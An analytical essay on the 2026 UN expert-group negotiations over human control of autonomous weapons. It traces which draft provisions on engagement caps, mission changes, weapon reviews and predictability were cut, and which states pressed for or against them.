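The strongest military argument against a cap on engagements comes from air defence. If twenty missiles approach a warship and its Phalanx gun is limited to ten engagements, the gun could stop firing while missiles are still approaching. It is also unclear whether a second burst at a damaged missile would count as a new engagement.

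This is a good argument against a low universal cap, but the December text did not contain such a cap. It recommended a limit without giving a number, so a crew on the open sea could set a very high one. With no civilians nearby, *H* is close to zero, and the number of engagements hardly affects the harm.

A cap on the number of targets matters for reusable drones and swarms, but is unnecessary for a loitering munition that destroys itself when it strikes. As EJIL: Talk! explains, the final characterisation covers a combination of "one or more weapons" and technological components operating together, so a hundred munitions that share target data could count as one weapon system. Without a cap, only the number of munitions would limit how many targets that system could strike.

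The cap on the number of strikes may have disappeared when the Chair revised the draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he told the group that one sub-paragraph was now essentially in line with the 2023 report's language, with clarifications to make it operational. He almost certainly meant the limits on operations, which in 2023 covered target types, duration and scope. Supporters of a cap could still plausibly argue that "scope" includes the number of strikes, but a government that disagrees can point out that states removed the express words.

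### Changing the mission in flight

Supporters of the rule on changes argued that a commander approves an operation based on facts about a particular area, period and type of target. If the weapon changed one of these, it would be carrying out an operation that nobody had assessed. The commander might not know about the change, and an investigator would struggle to decide who was responsible for the strike.

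Machine learning makes the problem harder to detect, because a weapon can change what it attacks while its instructions stay the same. For example, a munition might be programmed to find army lorries. After detecting several, its software could start to treat a canvas cover as strong evidence of a match and begin selecting farm lorries. Its target would still nominally be "army lorries", so a rule that protected only the written mission parameters might not apply. This is presumably why the December text named real-time machine learning.

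States also had to decide how large a change the rule should prohibit. The December text barred only significant modifications. In September the Chair replaced "substantially" with "material" throughout the text because he considered it less ambiguous. "Material" is probably the better test, because lawyers commonly use it for something that would affect a decision. A change would then be material if the commander would have had to repeat her assessment. Even a small change, such as moving a boundary by 200 metres, is material if it brings a school into the search area.

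The main military objections concern communications and self-protection. Enemy jamming can prevent a weapon from getting human approval, perhaps just when its original plan has failed. A drone may also have to respond to an attack within seconds. Türkiye addressed such cases on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, it understood the rule to allow a weapon to act autonomously within limits a human had already approved, for example to protect itself or navigate.

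Türkiye's interpretation seems right, and it answers most of the self-protection objection. A drone that flies around a storm or dodges a missile changes its route but not its targets. The commander can also authorise it beforehand to fire on incoming missiles. It would break the rule only if it added a new kind of target by itself, for instance by attacking a building from which someone had fired at it. Any civilians inside would want a human to assess that decision first.

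The communications objection is harder to dismiss. Under the rule, a munition without a radio link would have to continue within its original limits or end its mission, and it could lose a valuable target that had moved just outside the area. Commanders could reduce this risk by approving alternatives in advance, such as a second search area that planners had already checked. They could not plan for everything, so the rule would still take away some flexibility.

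The same objection can be made on humanitarian grounds. If a weapon detected a crowd and excluded that part of its search area, the operation would be safer, but the exclusion would still be a material change. According to Hankyoreh 21, the June text ruled out material changes that no human had made or approved. The magazine's description mentions no exception for changes that only restrict the weapon. Drafters could have avoided the problem by prohibiting only changes that extend the mission.

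Even with better wording, the rule might have missed some forms of drift. EJIL: Talk! notes that in a networked weapon, the sensor that finds a target and the unit that strikes it may change with the circumstances. If a weaker sensor replaces a better one during the operation, the chance of a mistake rises even though the area and target type stay the same.

Türkiye's statement referred to paragraph 36(d), but this is a different provision from paragraph 36(d) of the July draft, so the statement does not show that the rule on changes survived. In the July draft, sub-paragraph (d) concerned deactivation, judging by the order in which Human Rights Watch listed the measures. On 3 September the Chair split one sub-paragraph into two, apparently the one on the chain of command, and this moved the rule on changes from (c) to (d).

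The rule was therefore still in the draft on the afternoon of 4 September, when the Chair suspended the meeting until half past seven. A few days later, France listed limits on a weapon changing its mission parameters among the elements missing from the final report, and Hankyoreh 21 also reported the deletion. States most likely removed the rule that evening. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for weakening the text in general, but does not attribute this cut to either of them. Türkiye had said it was ready to join consensus under its own interpretation of the rule, so its objections alone do not explain the deletion.

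Switzerland and Brazil had warned against further cuts the day before the deletion, but both let the shorter text pass. On 3 September, Switzerland called the revised draft the "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward and said further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil called any "wholesale deletion or further dilution" untenable.

### Reviews of weapons that states have modified

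A recommendation on changes made to weapons between operations was also cut. Box IV of the December text had recommended that states review any further development or modification of an existing autonomous weapon that significantly affected its targeting functions or anticipated effects, to ensure that the modified weapon complied with IHL. An example would be a software update that enabled a munition to recognise a new type of vehicle.

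This provision differs from a requirement that a human check each target the software selects. Neither the December text nor the July draft, as Human Rights Watch described its measures, included such a requirement, which would have conflicted with the characterisation.

On 4 September the draft still contained a separate duty to review new weapons, and Türkiye insisted that day that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. Without a provision on modifications, a state can argue that an updated munition is still the weapon its lawyers approved years ago. That may be reasonable for a minor correction, but an update to the target-recognition software can change what the munition attacks as much as a new design would.

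France and the United States both wanted the experts to return to the subject. The American delegation said the group had not had time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. Treaty negotiations would have been one opportunity to do so, but American and Russian opposition prevented the November Review Conference from agreeing to hold them, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

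### Stopping the weapon

Deactivation, the measure closest to what most people would call control, is not among the reported cuts. The December version did not require a means of deactivating the weapon in time, though, because the words "and/or" let a state rely on a mechanism inside the weapon instead.

The names of these mechanisms in the December text come from the CCW's rules on mines. Amended Protocol II distinguishes self-destruction, self-neutralisation, which makes a mine inoperable without destroying it, and self-deactivation, which happens when an essential component such as a battery runs out. In mines, these mechanisms are meant to protect people who walk over the ground long after the fighting. An autonomous weapon that fails to find a target creates a similar danger if it lands with a live warhead.

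The alternative mechanisms also address the objection about lost communications, because a jammed munition cannot receive an order to stop but can still follow a timer. A radio link also creates a risk that an enemy could break into it and switch the weapon off.

A timer protects civilians much less during the attack. If families take shelter beside a tank while a munition is in flight, a timer may act too late, but an operator with a recall link can stop the attack. The American proposal of September 2026 on calling off attacks under way went further than the timer option, but it applied only where such measures were feasible. A state that had bought munitions without a recall link could argue that such measures were never feasible for those munitions.

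## Whether users must be able to predict and explain the weapon

Limits on a weapon's area, targets and flight time help only if the commander knows roughly what the weapon will do within those limits. Proportionality requires her to estimate the civilian harm before she launches, and she cannot do that without foreseeing how the weapon will behave. She also cannot choose a safer hour or a smaller search area without knowing which hours and areas are dangerous.

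Several delegations made this connection on 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. The United Kingdom pointed out that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires judgements about expected effects. Ukraine cited the "reasonable military commander", a standard that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed to assess decisions about attacks. The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking also for Utrecht University, wanted the text to explicitly require this foresight from the people planning an attack.

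The drafts of summer 2026 recommended that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, four terms the Chair called "the abilities". They also prohibited the use of a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. The final report contains neither provision.

### What the four terms mean

Delegations disagreed about whether the four terms had any settled meaning, but some offered definitions. On the morning of 2 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan said a weapon is predictable if people can anticipate its behaviour, and reliable if it behaves that way consistently. Italy associated explainability with understanding how a system operates and reaches an outcome. That afternoon, according to a separate United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom defined traceability as the ability to reconstruct a system's life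 cycle, the data behind it and the logic that led to its outputs.

Machine learning can undermine all four. Engineers give the software thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing rules for recognising a tank. The software then adjusts a very large number of internal values until its answers match the labels. If they train a loitering munition mostly on pictures of tanks in open country in summer, its behaviour may be hard to predict over snow or over a village full of farm machinery. It may also be unreliable, for instance if it recognises a tractor at noon but mistakes the same tractor for a tank at dusk, when the shadows are long.

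The other two problems appear after a strike. The munition destroys itself when it hits, so its pictures and calculations are lost unless it has transmitted them. The manufacturer may also have retrained the software without keeping the old version. In either case, investigators cannot trace what happened. Even with a complete record, they may be unable to explain why the software chose the target. They might know that it rated the tractor as 94 per cent likely to be a tank, but not which feature of the picture produced that figure. The calculation involves millions of values that have no meaning individually.

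Users can sometimes explain how a weapon works without being able to predict its effects. A soldier who lays a pressure-activated landmine can explain how it works but cannot predict who will step on it. It therefore matters whether a text requires a weapon's functions or its effects to be predictable.

Pakistan and Brazil argued that predictability and reliability let people judge an attack's effects beforehand, while traceability and explainability let a state establish afterwards who was responsible. Pakistan called the four terms the "load-bearing connection" between the paragraphs on control and those on accountability. When Türkiye said it was unsettled which individual bears responsibility for a strike that a weapon has chosen by itself, the Chair replied that this difficulty was why the text included terms such as traceability. Italy thought explainability was also useful before an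 attack, because it helps developers and users find unintended biases in a system.

### How the clause left the text and returned

An earlier version of the rolling text called on states to make the effects of autonomous weapons "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The Chair dropped this clause from the December version. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch quoted the clause and asked him to restore it, arguing that human control is not meaningful without these characteristics. Acheson reports that other participants in the January consultation also noticed the omission.

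Box III of the GGE on LAWS's December text still recommended that the people responsible for using a weapon be able to anticipate and control its effects "adequately", which covers most of what "predictable" means. Box IV recommended that states ensure an understanding of the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects through testing and training. The text had no equivalent of "traceable", although Box V required states to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents.

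Box IV opened with "in addition to their legal obligations", which set its recommendations apart from the law. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, asked for the phrase to be deleted because the campaign wanted states to negotiate the text into a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch had made the same request in January.

By June the four terms had returned. They were now among the measures for a weapon's life cycle, in what became paragraph 39(c) of the July draft report, whereas Human Rights Watch had discussed the old clause together with the measures for human control. The ICRC described the July wording as requiring the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable".

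In August the Chair suggested two changes to the clause, by then numbered 40(c). The first was to remove "adequately" because some delegations found it ambiguous, a change that caused much of the trouble in September. The second was to extend predictability from the weapon's operation to its effects. Under his version, States should ensure that the targeting functions operate in a predictable and reliable manner, and that the weapon's functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable.

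### "Adequately" predictable

Türkiye told the group on 2 September that absolute predictability is "not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". It argued that, without a qualifier, readers could take the clause to require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, including one with a human operator. It asked the Chair to restore "adequately" or use an equivalent such as "sufficiently" or "to the extent feasible".

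Türkiye was right about the limits of testing. Suppose engineers fly the munition past farm vehicles 300 times and it never mistakes one for a tank. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 error-free trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 error-free trials, and no number of trials could prove that the rate is zero.

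This objection concerns only the wording. France welcomed the return of the four terms but wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", words it traced to the group's 2023 report. It said that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary in a weapon that uses machine learning. Australia, Singapore and Japan also supported a qualifier. Australia's version is perhaps the most useful because it states a purpose: a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement on which lawful use depends. Norway thought that nobody reading the clause in good faith would take it to require certainty, but was willing to consider the French wording.

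The calculation also depends on trials that resemble combat. Three hundred flights over a dry training ground reveal little about how the weapon will perform in a muddy village. Delegations argued about this when discussing the neighbouring sub-paragraph on testing, from which the Chair had removed the word "realistic" as unclear. Ireland, Australia and Mexico wanted it back, and Ireland doubted that purely virtual simulations would be enough. Utrecht University also regretted that "variable" had been cut before "environments", because without it a state could test its weapon in only a few kinds of place.

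Others worried that tests could become too realistic. The Chair said the wording had evolved to keep battlefields from becoming testing grounds, and Brazil warned against any change that might suggest testing in real operations. Building on a Russian proposal, the ICRC suggested simulations "representative of" the expected operational environment as far as feasible. India, Singapore, Belgium and Panama supported this, so a solution seems to have been close.

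### Unclear terms

Russia complained that it did not know what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them in practice. It offered to work on definitions but said it would have difficulty accepting the terms without them. The United Arab Emirates also said there was no agreed technical or legal definition, although it supported "an appropriate level" of predictability and reliability.

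India could work with "predictable" and "reliable", given a suitable qualifier, but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable". It said that the latter two were not IHL terms and lacked a common interpretation, and that it did not know what they would entail for the design of a weapon.

Delegations understood "traceable" in different ways. In the same statement, India proposed "proper tracing and record keeping" throughout a weapon's life, to stop armed groups and terrorists from acquiring it. That kind of tracing establishes where a weapon has been. The British delegation explained a few hours later that, in discussions of responsible AI, the term generally concerns the data and logic behind an output. It did not object to traceability in that sense, but preferred to refer only to explainability because the two are closely related. They still differ, because a complete log may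 show which sensor reading preceded a strike without showing why the software reacted to it.

Supporters of the clause did not deny that the terms needed work. Utrecht University called the uncertainty "a valid concern", and Italy recognised that delegations understood the terms differently. Italy and Austria offered to consider other wording, as long as the safeguards remained. Norway replied that the group was proposing elements for later work, and that nobody can settle every interpretation of a concept. Ireland wanted the words in the text so that "our successors can carry them forward".

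Norway's reply is persuasive if the text is a list of topics for future negotiators to settle, but less persuasive to a state worried about what its weapons designers would have to do. Definitions could have fully met Russia's stated objection and perhaps most of India's. Russia might still have rejected the clause, since it told the Review Conference's preparatory meeting a few days later that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

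### Objections to the idea itself

China wanted to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" and keep only "reliable", arguing that international rules should not interfere too deeply in matters for national regulation. It objected to an international text setting such requirements at all, so defining the terms or qualifying them with an adverb would not have resolved its objection.

The United States also objected to the substance. It maintained that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, so it wanted any such measure tied to the rules on attack. It proposed instead that states ensure people could understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects and use it in compliance with those rules. States would do this through testing, including reliability tests. The proposal kept part of the clause but dropped traceability and explainability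 as separate aims.

In practice, the American condition removes less than it seems to, because a commander who has no idea what a weapon will do cannot apply proportionality. The rules on attack therefore already give her a reason to understand it. They give an army much less reason to keep the records an investigator would need, so the loss of traceability matters more.

Israel, like India, found "explainable" and "traceable" unclear and did not see how they related to compliance with IHL. It also thought that requiring predictable effects might suggest more certainty than IHL demands. It proposed keeping only the first half of the clause, with "sufficiently" or "adequately" before "predictable". The targeting functions would then have to be predictable, but the text would no longer address whether their effects were. Yet a weapon such as a landmine can function exactly as its designers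 intended and still have effects that its user could not foresee.

### The ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects

The ban was stronger than the clause on the four terms, which used "should". In the December 2025 text, it covered the use of weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". It became paragraph 32 in 2026. The ICRC listed it among the elements that states had to keep, arguing that it and the four terms together put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

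Israel asked the group to delete "anticipated". Article 51 of Additional Protocol I classes an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires, but it does not mention anticipating those effects. Israel argued that commanders must make reasonable efforts before an attack to assess the expected harm, using the information reasonably available to them. It said that the law does not make a weapon's lawfulness depend on whether its effects can be anticipated, and that nobody could comply with such a condition because the unexpected often happens in war.

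The description of the commander's duty is sound, but it does not conflict with the ban as drafted. A commander who carefully estimates a weapon's effects and turns out to be wrong has not used a weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate. The ban also demanded only as much anticipation as IHL requires, "in the circumstances of their use". If that was still too strict, the ban could have used the phrase "effects that can be reasonably anticipated", which Canada had proposed the day before for the paragraph on context.

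Israel identified one real difference between its wording and the Chair's. They could lead to different results for a weapon whose effects are hard to predict but easy to confine. For example, a munition might be released over a fenced stretch of desert where nobody can predict which enemy vehicle it will hit, if any, but no civilian is within its reach. Israel would consider its effects limited and its use lawful. A critic could object under paragraph 32 that the users had not anticipated the effects, although the users could answer that they had anticipated the most important one, the absence of civilian harm. Such cases are probably rare. Near a town, a commander who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects will usually have no sound way of limiting them either.

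The United States objected on different grounds: it could work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting effects, but found the paragraph unclear and thought it duplicated paragraph 35, which allowed the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law. The complaint about duplication concerned drafting, and it would also have applied to the other prohibitions, since paragraph 35 covered those too. The United States had also co-sponsored the 2023 draft articles, which set a similar test for developing autonomous weapons.

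The two critics also contradicted each other, so a government could reject the paragraph for either one's reason but not for both. The United States argued that existing prohibitions already cover weapons with unforeseeable effects, which would make the ban a duplicate, while Israel called the ban a new legal standard.

Austria replied that the ban fully reflected the basic principles of IHL and that the concerns were hard to understand. Panama agreed that the ban reflected the law on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Austria overstated its case when it added that no delegation had questioned the paragraph before, because Israel and the United States both said that they had. Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not be used" and to add a sentence from the group's 2019 report on the risks to consider during design and testing, but it did not ask for the ban's removal.

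The ban was apparently still in the revised draft of 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair announced only one removal that morning, the paragraph on manufacture and acquisition, and the paragraphs before it kept their numbers. The rule on changes to the mission was paragraph 37(d) in that draft, but Türkiye cited it as 36(d) the next day, so an earlier paragraph, possibly the ban, had probably been removed by then. The ban was gone after the closed meetings that followed, so critics of an unpredictable weapon have to rely on the general rules against indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

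### What "can be understood" leaves

The draft of 3 September also kept the four terms, and the Chair added an explanation of what each required. He changed the opening of the same paragraph so that states were asked to ensure that the weapon "can be understood", rather than that people understood it. The United States had proposed the quoted phrase the day before. The Chair's reason for the change was that an understanding "is difficult to ensure".

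The phrase was therefore already in the text alongside the four terms, and it stayed when they were removed. The Chair did not mention the four terms when he presented the adopted report to the preparatory meeting. According to the United Nations transcript, he described a requirement that "the use and anticipated effects" of autonomous weapons in different circumstances can be understood.

The word "can" matters because a weapon's effects can be understood even when the people responsible do not understand them. This would be the case if an army bought the tank-hunting munition with a thorough manual on its errors in snow and at dusk, but nobody in the unit that launches it had read the manual. The texts also differ on who must be able to understand the effects. The clause that the Chair dropped in 2025 named the people responsible for using the weapon, and the British proposal of 2 September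 named those who make decisions about its development and use. The Chair's summary names nobody, so a state might argue that it is enough if the manufacturer's engineers could work out what the weapon will do.

Still, the phrase preserves some of the four terms' purpose. Understanding a weapon's anticipated effects requires some ability to predict them, and a weapon that behaves erratically is hard to understand. Utrecht University had argued on 2 September that the substance of the clause could survive without the four terms, because other paragraphs already covered most of it. It said that the ban covered predictability, that the rule on changes to the mission and the paragraph on testing partly covered reliability, and that the requirement of understanding covered explainability. This was a sensible fallback, but states later removed both the ban and the rule on changes.

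Utrecht found traceability the term least represented elsewhere. It proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations saying that states should keep records, "such as operational logs", that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. The next day the Chair instead shortened that paragraph to what he called its essence, to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. If the munition hits a tractor at dusk, its designers may be able to explain in general why it confuses tractors with tanks. Without a log, investigators may never learn whether it made that error or someone had given it the wrong target.

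## Which states strengthened the control wording and which weakened it

By the last session of the expert group, most governments that spoke about human control took one of three positions. Some wanted binding new rules and pressed for firm wording that a treaty could reuse. Others prioritized a text that every major military power could accept. A third group thought existing law was enough, or that each state should choose its own forms of control, and asked for most of the changes that weakened the wording. The groups overlapped, and a state's view of a treaty did not always predict its view of specific wording. Finland, for instance, supported negotiations but would accept "human control" only with the qualifier "context-appropriate".

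### States that wanted binding rules

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan and Panama were among the states that wanted a treaty with prohibitions and regulations. They worried mainly that general principles leave too much to national interpretation. For example, two armies with the same loitering munition could apply the same rules of IHL and still disagree on whether its operators must be able to recall it. At the Review Conference's preparatory meeting, a few days after the group adopted its report, Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations transcript. New Zealand argued that a treaty would give states common obligations and a durable framework.

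Belgium told the group in March 2026 that commanders want predictable weapons and a clear framework because they will have to answer for what goes wrong, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. It said manufacturers and software developers also wanted guidance because they face legal risks of their own. This argument is a good reply to the objection that control rules only hamper armies, although commanders could also get clarity from national doctrine.

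Supporters of a treaty differed on its form. Norway wanted a binding instrument but also a mandate that allowed for guidelines, and Switzerland was open to combining legally and politically binding parts. South Africa wanted negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW, where the consensus rule let opponents block a treaty.

### States that put agreement first

Singapore told the preparatory meeting that binding rules would be the "gold standard", but that premature rules would hardly be effective without the states that have the most advanced weapons. South Korea wanted "all major states" in the process. Japan wanted universal norms that balance humanitarian and security considerations, and the United Kingdom wanted above all to preserve the consensus the group had just reached.

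Australia, Canada, France and Germany similarly accepted wording in the final week that they would not have chosen. France and Germany were also close to the first group, because both had called for negotiations in 2025. France told the preparatory meeting that the next mandate could be to negotiate, but that it would work towards any mandate all states could join.

This approach gives the most leverage to the governments that need an agreement least. If a text's value depends on American and Russian acceptance, those two governments can ask for cuts and offer little in return. Defenders of the approach would correctly say that neither government would have kept the promises that were cut, and that a stronger text they rejected would not have governed their weapons. But many other countries also make, buy and use autonomous weapons, and the cuts removed the stronger wording for them too.

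### States that relied on existing law

The United States, Russia, India, Israel and Türkiye all accepted that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. They resisted new obligations, for different reasons.

Russia argued at the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm that war does, so restrictions might leave civilians worse off. Greater accuracy could save lives, but the argument holds only for weapons that work reliably, so it is a poor reason to leave reliability out of the text. Russia's stated objection to the reliability clause was instead that nobody had defined its terms.

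The United States favoured something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026, Reuters). At the preparatory meeting it asked for more sessions, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to these weapons. President Trump had also ordered the Pentagon in June to update its autonomous weapons policy within 90 days, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026, for the South Korean broadcaster SBS). An agreed international standard might have limited what the Pentagon could include in the new policy.

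India did not want rules to impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technologies, and it stressed that states live in "different security realities". It preferred to continue deliberating and to let governments compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. Türkiye wanted to protect its defence industry and opposed using the group's work as a step towards a treaty. Israel said the least about the future, apart from insisting that the report did not prejudge the nature of its recommendations.

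These five states split in October 2026, when the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The resolution passed by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, the United States, Russia and Israel voted against it, along with Belarus and North Korea. India and Türkiye did not vote against it. A state could support the resolution without supporting a treaty, because "instrument" leaves the legal form open.

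### China

China fits none of the three groups well. It told the preparatory meeting that it supports "continuous development of rules" for emerging technologies within the convention, which goes further than Russia's view that no new restrictions are needed. It also did not vote against the October resolution. But it had opposed three of the four terms on predictability because it wanted to leave such requirements to national regulation.

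China's statement to the preparatory meeting also mentioned "consensus-based negotiations", but these concerned the group's next mandate and did not commit China to negotiating a treaty. The safest reading is that China accepts international rules in principle but opposes detailed technical requirements for its weapons.

### How positions moved after 2023

The largest split was among the six sponsors of the 2023 draft articles. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom stayed near the middle, while the United States moved away from them. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the US position had hardened in the six months before September 2026.

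That description is only partly right for the control wording. The United States became more flexible about the term itself, refusing "human control" in March but accepting "control", exercised by human beings, in September. Its position on predictability hardened, because it opposed a prohibition with a test much like the one it had sponsored three years earlier.

Supporters of a treaty gave up more. Many had begun by seeking "meaningful human control" and a ban on weapons that lack it. They settled for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in 2025, and a year later for "control and human judgement" with no such ban. In March 2026, Belgium reminded the group that states seeking a strong framework had "already made significant concessions", and asked others for similar flexibility. India changed its tone more than its position. In 2025 it had objected to the Chair's phrase as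 a new concept, but it later called the adopted elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation".

The table lists wording that states sought in open meetings or missed in the adopted report.

| State | Direction | Wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Portugal | Stronger | "Human" directly before "control" | Not adopted, but the report still provides that humans exercise control |
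| Austria | Stronger | Ban on weapons with effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Cut |
| Brazil, Mexico | Stronger | Predictability and traceability | Cut |
| Norway | Stronger | Human authorisation of material changes to the mission | Cut |
| Germany | Stronger | A human role "beyond meaningless involvement" | "Involvement" did not become the main noun |
| South Korea | Compromise | "Human judgement and control" | In the drafts from May 2025 to July 2026 |
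| Finland | Compromise | "Context-appropriate" | In the main phrase until December 2025 |
| France, Australia | Compromise | A qualifier such as "sufficiently" before "predictable" | Whole clause cut |
| United Kingdom, Japan | More flexible | "Control and human judgement" | Adopted |
| United States | Weaker | "Control and human judgement" instead of "human control" | Adopted |
| Israel | Weaker | No ban that depends on "anticipated" effects | Ban cut |
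| India | Weaker | No "explainable" or "traceable" | Both cut |
| Russia | Weaker | No undefined terms such as "predictability" | Terms cut |
| China | Weaker | No "predictable", "explainable" or "traceable" | All cut |
| Türkiye | Weaker | No new legal standard of control | On record as Türkiye's own understanding |

A match between a state's request and the outcome does not prove that the state caused the outcome. Five of the states in the table objected to some or all of the four terms on predictability, and any one of these states could have blocked consensus.

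### The statement of the 42 states

On 5 September 2025, the last day of that month's session, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to start negotiating in the CCW from the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) called the statement one of the highlights of the meeting. The signatories included it in a working paper for the annual meeting of states parties, and the United Nations (2025) published the paper with their names.

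The signatories included France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden, as well as Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan. The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada did not sign. The Netherlands, whose ambassador was chairing the talks, did not sign either. Kiribati and Thailand, which attended as observers, associated themselves with the paper.

The signatories called the text a work in progress but "a sufficient basis" for negotiating an instrument, and proposed to settle remaining differences during the negotiations. They did not say the instrument had to be binding, which probably made it easier for some of them to sign.

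Support grew quickly in 2026. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) counted over 40 supporters at the start of the March session and over 70 by the end, after a group of African states joined. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76. The joint statement, which Brazil delivered for 47 states, had gained only five signatories by then. Algeria spoke separately for the African states parties, so most of the growth apparently came from Africa.

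The statement had a tactical drawback. The text the 42 states endorsed in 2025 still contained the clause on predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable effects. A year later, Norway, Ireland and Brazil regretted the loss of such wording but still considered the shorter report a sufficient basis for negotiations. An opponent of the clause could reasonably have expected this, and so had little reason to fear that deleting it would prevent an agreement.

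### The last week of talks

The final session ran from Monday 31 August to the early hours of Saturday 5 September 2026. Delegations debated the control paragraphs in open meetings on Tuesday and Wednesday, so the positions they took there are on the public record. They continued in an informal meeting on Wednesday evening, and the Chair circulated a revised draft on Thursday morning.

Fifteen states gave first reactions around midday on Thursday, and none rejected the draft, according to the United Nations transcript. South Korea, Canada and France said they could accept it as it stood, and Portugal said it would "happily support" it. Russia called the draft a step in the right direction but wanted more changes, and said it had not had time to study the new wording. The United States found the overall approach balanced and described the remaining work as "a technical exercise" of stating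 the law correctly.

The Chair had already made an important cut by removing the paragraph on making and acquiring weapons. He left the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening because he thought it "a better venue" for settling them together.

In the nine-minute public recording of Friday afternoon's meeting, the Chair explained how to read the characterisation, Türkiye made its statement, and the Chair suspended the meeting until half past seven. The draft still contained the rule against unapproved changes to the mission at that point, but the adopted report does not. The adopted report also omits the four terms on predictability, the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects and the reference to ethical considerations. The transcripts therefore show roughly when some of the wording was removed, but not who asked for the removal.

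### What anonymous sources add

Two diplomats told Le Poidevin on Friday, before the evening meeting, that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, although a majority supported the draft. Two diplomats also said that Washington had formally asked at least six countries to back its position. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus.

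The Washington Post published a fuller account on 26 September, relying on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had reviewed, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). As Yu summarises the article, American and Russian diplomats intensively revised the text in the last 15 hours, in a closed meeting, after the cameras had been switched off and civil society observers asked to leave. One source called the process "a death of a thousand cuts". The United States and Russia each had about ten legal experts at the meeting, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller teams could not keep up with the redrafting.

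The timing fits the public record. Fifteen hours before the early hours of Saturday was about midday on Friday, and the rule on changes to the mission disappeared after that afternoon's meeting. The two governments' public positions also fit, since both had objected in open session to some of the wording that was removed. Human Rights Watch blamed them by name, as did Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, in an AFP report published by Pakistan's Express Tribune.

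However, only the unnamed sources support the claim that the two delegations led the redrafting, and they may come from governments that lost wording they wanted. Nobody has published a record of who proposed each deletion. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the newspaper's questions. A government that saw the remaining work as a technical legal exercise would probably also send a large legal team, whatever effect that had on smaller delegations.

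According to Yu, the newspaper reported that the two countries had removed a requirement for human review before attacks on AI-selected targets, but the earlier drafts do not appear to have contained such a requirement. The newspaper may have meant the rule that a human must approve changes to the mission, or the recommendation that states review modified weapons.

### Austria's complaint and why the majority accepted the cuts

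Austria complained on the record that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, after three years of work on the text. Other governments described the same losses more gently. Norway said that some measures "did not reach sufficient maturity in time", and the United States said that the group had lacked the time to agree on them. Lack of time is a weak explanation for the loss of the predictability clause, which had been in earlier versions of the rolling text and which delegations had debated at length that week.

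Some delegations had foreseen that requiring consensus could lead to heavy cuts. In March, Pakistan recalled the end of the 2023 talks, when delegates sat until one or two in the morning being asked what they could live with and "ended up deleting almost everything". Belgium warned of a "deleting through consensus spree" and suggested drafting the report so that states could preserve the rolling text without each having to endorse every word. The Chair instead put the elements into the report's conclusions, where every sentence needed consensus.

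Supporters of a treaty also needed an agreement more than Russia did, because they wanted a text to take to the Review Conference. The Chair said in March that he would consider it a failure to report only a good discussion. Russia said that if the group failed to agree on recommendations, it would "really not be a tragedy". That remark concerned only one section of the report, but a delegation that can do without a result will usually get more of its changes accepted in late-night talks.

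### Türkiye's understanding of the adopted wording

Türkiye had wanted a clause in the text saying that the elements would create no new obligations, but the Chair had been reluctant to add one. On Friday afternoon, Türkiye achieved something similar for itself by stating how it understood the report it was about to accept. It had planned to make the statement after the adoption but made it earlier, and the Chair agreed to put it on the record.

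According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye declared that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control. It read "must" throughout the report as referring to duties a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading a paragraph that restates a duty from that treaty adds nothing to Türkiye's obligations. It also declined to acknowledge that such paragraphs reflect customary law, which would bind it without a treaty. It said that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data.

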